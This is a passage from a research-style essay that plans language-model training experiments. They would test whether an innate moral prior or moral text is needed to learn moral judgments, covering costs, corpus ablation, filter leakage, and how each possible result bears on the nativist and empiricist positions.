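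That is still modest compared with some published experiments. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models across 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random starts, using about 820,000 H100 hours. A total of 180 runs is not unusual either. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents made about 10,000 short training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200 hours.

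The largest data budget accounts for 90% of the cost, so researchers should cut there first. They could drop the 30 models that have a prior and train on 10 billion words, which would save 60% of the total cost. If the prior still helped at 1 billion words, they could restore some of these models. They could also drop the five models with no prior and an intact 10-billion-word corpus, because the matched control has lost only a few per cent of its text and should behave almost identically. The remaining 145 models would cost about $47,000 before tuning.

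The experiment should keep the 100-million-word models, since they matter most for the debate about children and account for less than 1% of the cost. Training 20 of them per condition instead of five would add about $4,300 and make a 1.8-point difference as easy to detect as a 4-point difference is with five.

### Why success counts for more than failure

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, use "advantage" to mean anything, innate or environmental, that makes successful learning more likely. If a network learns a rule without a particular advantage, people probably don't need that advantage to learn the rule either, as long as the network has no other important advantage that people lack.

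If the network fails, the result is harder to interpret, because people might succeed thanks to something else the network lacked, such as the tears and scoldings that text leaves out. To conclude that people need the missing advantage, researchers would have to give the network everything else a person has and show that it still fails. Removing text from a network's training data is much easier than adding a child's experiences, so Warstadt and Bowman conclude that these experiments are better at supporting empiricist claims than nativist ones.

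The argument holds only if the network's advantages over people don't explain its success. Networks read edited, punctuated text and can hold a long passage in memory exactly. Wilcox and colleagues doubt that receiving text already divided into words is enough to discredit a result, but they think the amount of text can be. They require, at minimum, that the network see no more examples of the phenomenon being studied than a person typically does. For morality, this means counting the moral remarks in the corpus as well as the total number of words.

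Warstadt and Bowman also give a formula for a learner's innate advantage:

A(L) = Σ P(e), summed over the environments e in which learner L reaches an acceptable generalization

P(e) is the probability of growing up in environment e. If half of all children hear plenty of talk about fairness, 30% hear some and 20% hear almost none, a learner that succeeds in the first two environments has an advantage of 0.8. A moral prior that made it succeed in the third too would raise the advantage to 1. The comparison is fair only if both learners face the same mix of environments, which is another reason to hold the text mixture fixed. Nobody can calculate this advantage for children, so researchers have to judge whether a network's inductive bias is more helpful than a child's.

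Research on critical periods illustrates the asymmetry. People usually find it harder to learn a language later in life, but neural networks stay much more adaptable late in training. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) treats this as strong evidence that experience alone need not produce the human pattern, but only weak evidence that innate mechanisms are necessary, since a different artificial learner might show the pattern without them.

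### What each result would mean

Researchers should set the criteria for each result before training starts. A prior could count as helping if it raises moral scores by at least 4 points without raising scores on factual questions as much. An ablated network could count as recovering if it scores within 4 points of its matched control and the uncertainty is small enough to rule out a larger gap. The first four rows below concern the prior and the last two concern the text, so more than one could apply.

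| Result | Most natural reading | What each side would concede |
|---|---|---|
| The moral prior helps only when data is scarce | More text can replace the prior for this network | Nativists concede that a general learner can manage with enough data. If the prior still helps at 100 million words, empiricists concede that this network needed more than a child's budget |
| The moral prior helps at every budget | The text lacks something the prior supplies, or the network can't extract it | Empiricists concede that up to 10 billion words of this text did not replace the prior |
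| The moral prior never helps | It is unnecessary if all the networks do well | If they do well at 100 million words, nativists concede that a child's budget can be enough. If they all do badly, neither side concedes anything |
| The non-moral prior helps just as much | General concepts or practice at learning rules explain the benefit | Nativists concede that the useful bias need not be about morality. Empiricists concede that this network needed some preparation |
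| The ablated network recovers with scale | Other text contains enough indirect evidence | Both sides concede that the removed moral text is unnecessary at the larger budget |
| The ablated network does not recover | Moral text supplies something that the other text doesn't | Anyone who thinks moral judgment follows from general knowledge of people concedes that this network did not get there that way |

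**If the prior helps only when data is scarce**, the interpretation depends on how much data it takes for the benefit to disappear. If it disappears by 100 million words, a network without a moral prior has learned from a child's data budget what Mikhail thinks a general learner could not, which is strong evidence against his view. If it disappears only at 10 billion words, the network needed a hundred childhoods' worth of text to succeed. Its failure at 100 million words would be weak evidence about children, because a better general-purpose network might close the gap.

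**A prior that helps at every budget** would not be enough to establish nativism, because the other networks' failure to catch up could have more than one explanation. In grammar, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* reports that networks beat chance on the rules for words like "himself" after about 10 million words but levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million, while children reach 90% by age six. The text may contain structure that current networks can't exploit, or children may have something beyond this kind of statistical learning. The same two explanations would be possible if networks levelled off on moral judgments.

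Nativists could still value part of this result if networks with the moral prior reached human-like judgment on child-sized text. That would show that the prior and the text are enough together, which nobody has yet shown for any proposed moral faculty.

**Finding that the prior never helps** is informative only if the network still had the prior after training on ordinary text. Before the main test, researchers should check this with training examples that fit two rules, only one of which the prior favours. A network that still has the prior should favour that rule. If it doesn't, the experiment has tested the distillation method rather than the prior. If it does, and networks without the prior also judge well, this shows that the prior is unnecessary.

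**If a non-moral prior helps the network as much as a moral one**, that would be strong evidence that a specifically moral prior isn't needed, since the network would succeed without it. Children might still need innate concepts of agents, goals and causes, but an empiricist can accept that.

**If the ablated network recovers**, researchers should check the filter before crediting indirect evidence. Suppose again that 2% of ordinary text is moral and the filter catches 95% of it. At 10 billion words, the "clean" corpus would still contain 10 million words of moral text, five times as many as an intact corpus of 100 million words contains, so leakage alone could explain the recovery. Limiting the leftover moral text to 100,000 words would require a filter that catches 99.95%. Where that isn't possible, researchers should use the add-back test to estimate how much the leftover text contributes.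 A recovery that leakage couldn't explain would be strong evidence that a learner with that budget doesn't need the removed moral text.

**If the ablated network does not recover**, the result supports nativism less than it may seem to. The matched control also has no moral prior, so if it judged well, it must have learned from the moral text that the ablated network lacked. This fits Nichols's account. But the ablated network's failure would not show that people need moral talk, since they can also learn from what they see and feel.

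### Whether any result could be decisive

No single result could settle whether people have an innate moral prior. But if a network with no moral prior learned the distinction between means and side effects from a realistic corpus of 100 million words or fewer, that could come close to settling the narrower question of whether a child's verbal experience contains enough evidence for a general learner to learn it. Even then, each side could try to dispute the conclusion.

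Either side could blame the filter for an unwelcome result. If the ablated network did well, a nativist could say the corpus still contained moral talk. If it did badly, an empiricist could say the filter had removed ordinary knowledge about people. The add-back test addresses the first complaint, and the matched control and factual questions address the second. Both sides should also read a sample of what the filter removed and what it left before training begins.

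A nativist could also say that the experimenters chose the wrong moral prior. The best reply is to let nativists write the prior themselves. Once the pipeline exists, testing another prior on one 100-million-word corpus would take five runs and cost about $160, not counting tuning and distillation, so researchers could test a dozen. Some nativists may decline to specify a prior in enough detail to sample from. Their theory would then make no prediction about how much data the prior saves, though it could still be true.

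A third way to dispute the result is to fault the test itself by saying that the stories were too easy, too strange or solvable from a single word. To limit this, each side could write half of the stories and look for shortcuts in the other side's half, and children could judge the same stories. Both sides should then accept the final set before seeing any scores.

Researchers could still dispute the choice of network. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) argues that researchers can't compare a network fairly with theories of human cognition without clearly understanding the network's inductive biases. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that networks and children learn under poorly matched conditions and that the evidence highlights the importance of innate linguistic priors.

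Bowers's objection is strong when a network has more of something than a child does, such as moral text or repetition, and much weaker when it has less. Repeating the child-scale conditions with several very different network designs would also help, because success across them would be hard to attribute to the biases of any one design.

### From small models to large ones

For the debate about children, the models that matter are those trained on a child-sized amount of text, whether or not their results hold for larger models. Judging whether a moral prior would still help a model trained on trillions of words requires extrapolating from much smaller models, since even the largest budget here is less than a thousandth of Llama 3's.

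Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models can be used to predict which of two corpora will give a model with 1 billion parameters the higher average score. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right corpus about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors come from noise, but one corpus can also overtake another as models grow, and no comparison at a single small size can predict that.

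Results on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, were harder to predict than the average, and they were difficult to predict at every size. Small models were little help in predicting them until their training compute passed a threshold. Moral tests may well behave the same way. If so, a prior that made no difference at 10 million words could still matter at 1 billion, which is a good reason to measure several budgets instead of extrapolating from one.

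Measuring the probability that models give to correct answers, instead of counting right answers, may help. On two programming tests, the share of problems that small models solved did not reliably predict which corpus was better, but the probability they gave to correct answers did so about 80% of the time. Moral tests that compare the odds of "bad" and "good" already produce a similar graded score.

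DataDecide also makes it possible to run a pilot without training any models. One of its 25 corpora is an ordinary web collection with Reddit removed, and its models come in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Reddit contains a lot of explicit moral judgment, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Researchers could download the models trained with and without Reddit and give them the moral test. Removing Reddit also removes jokes and discussions of hobbies and football, so a difference wouldn't prove that moral text was responsible. But models trained on versions of the same collection without computer code offer a rough comparison, and the pilot would show whether the test can detect any effect of the corpus at these sizes.

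### Replaceable does not mean absent

Even a clear success at child scale would leave nativists with a good reply. Warstadt and Bowman point out that people may be born with knowledge they could have learned, because an individual who already has crucial knowledge is better off than one who has to acquire it. A child who had to learn from experience that hurting others provokes anger might suffer badly in the process, so evolution could have favoured being born with that knowledge even if experience would eventually have taught it.

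The success would still change what nativists have to explain. Mikhail infers an innate faculty from how little evidence children have. That inference would fail if a network learned the same distinctions from no more evidence than a child has. The case for the faculty would then have to rest on something else, such as what infants do before they have had much chance to learn. In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021), the linguist Tal Linzen says that if a simulation shows there is plenty of data for learning some phenomenon, "maybe there's nothing to explain!" That goes too far if it means that no innate bias exists.
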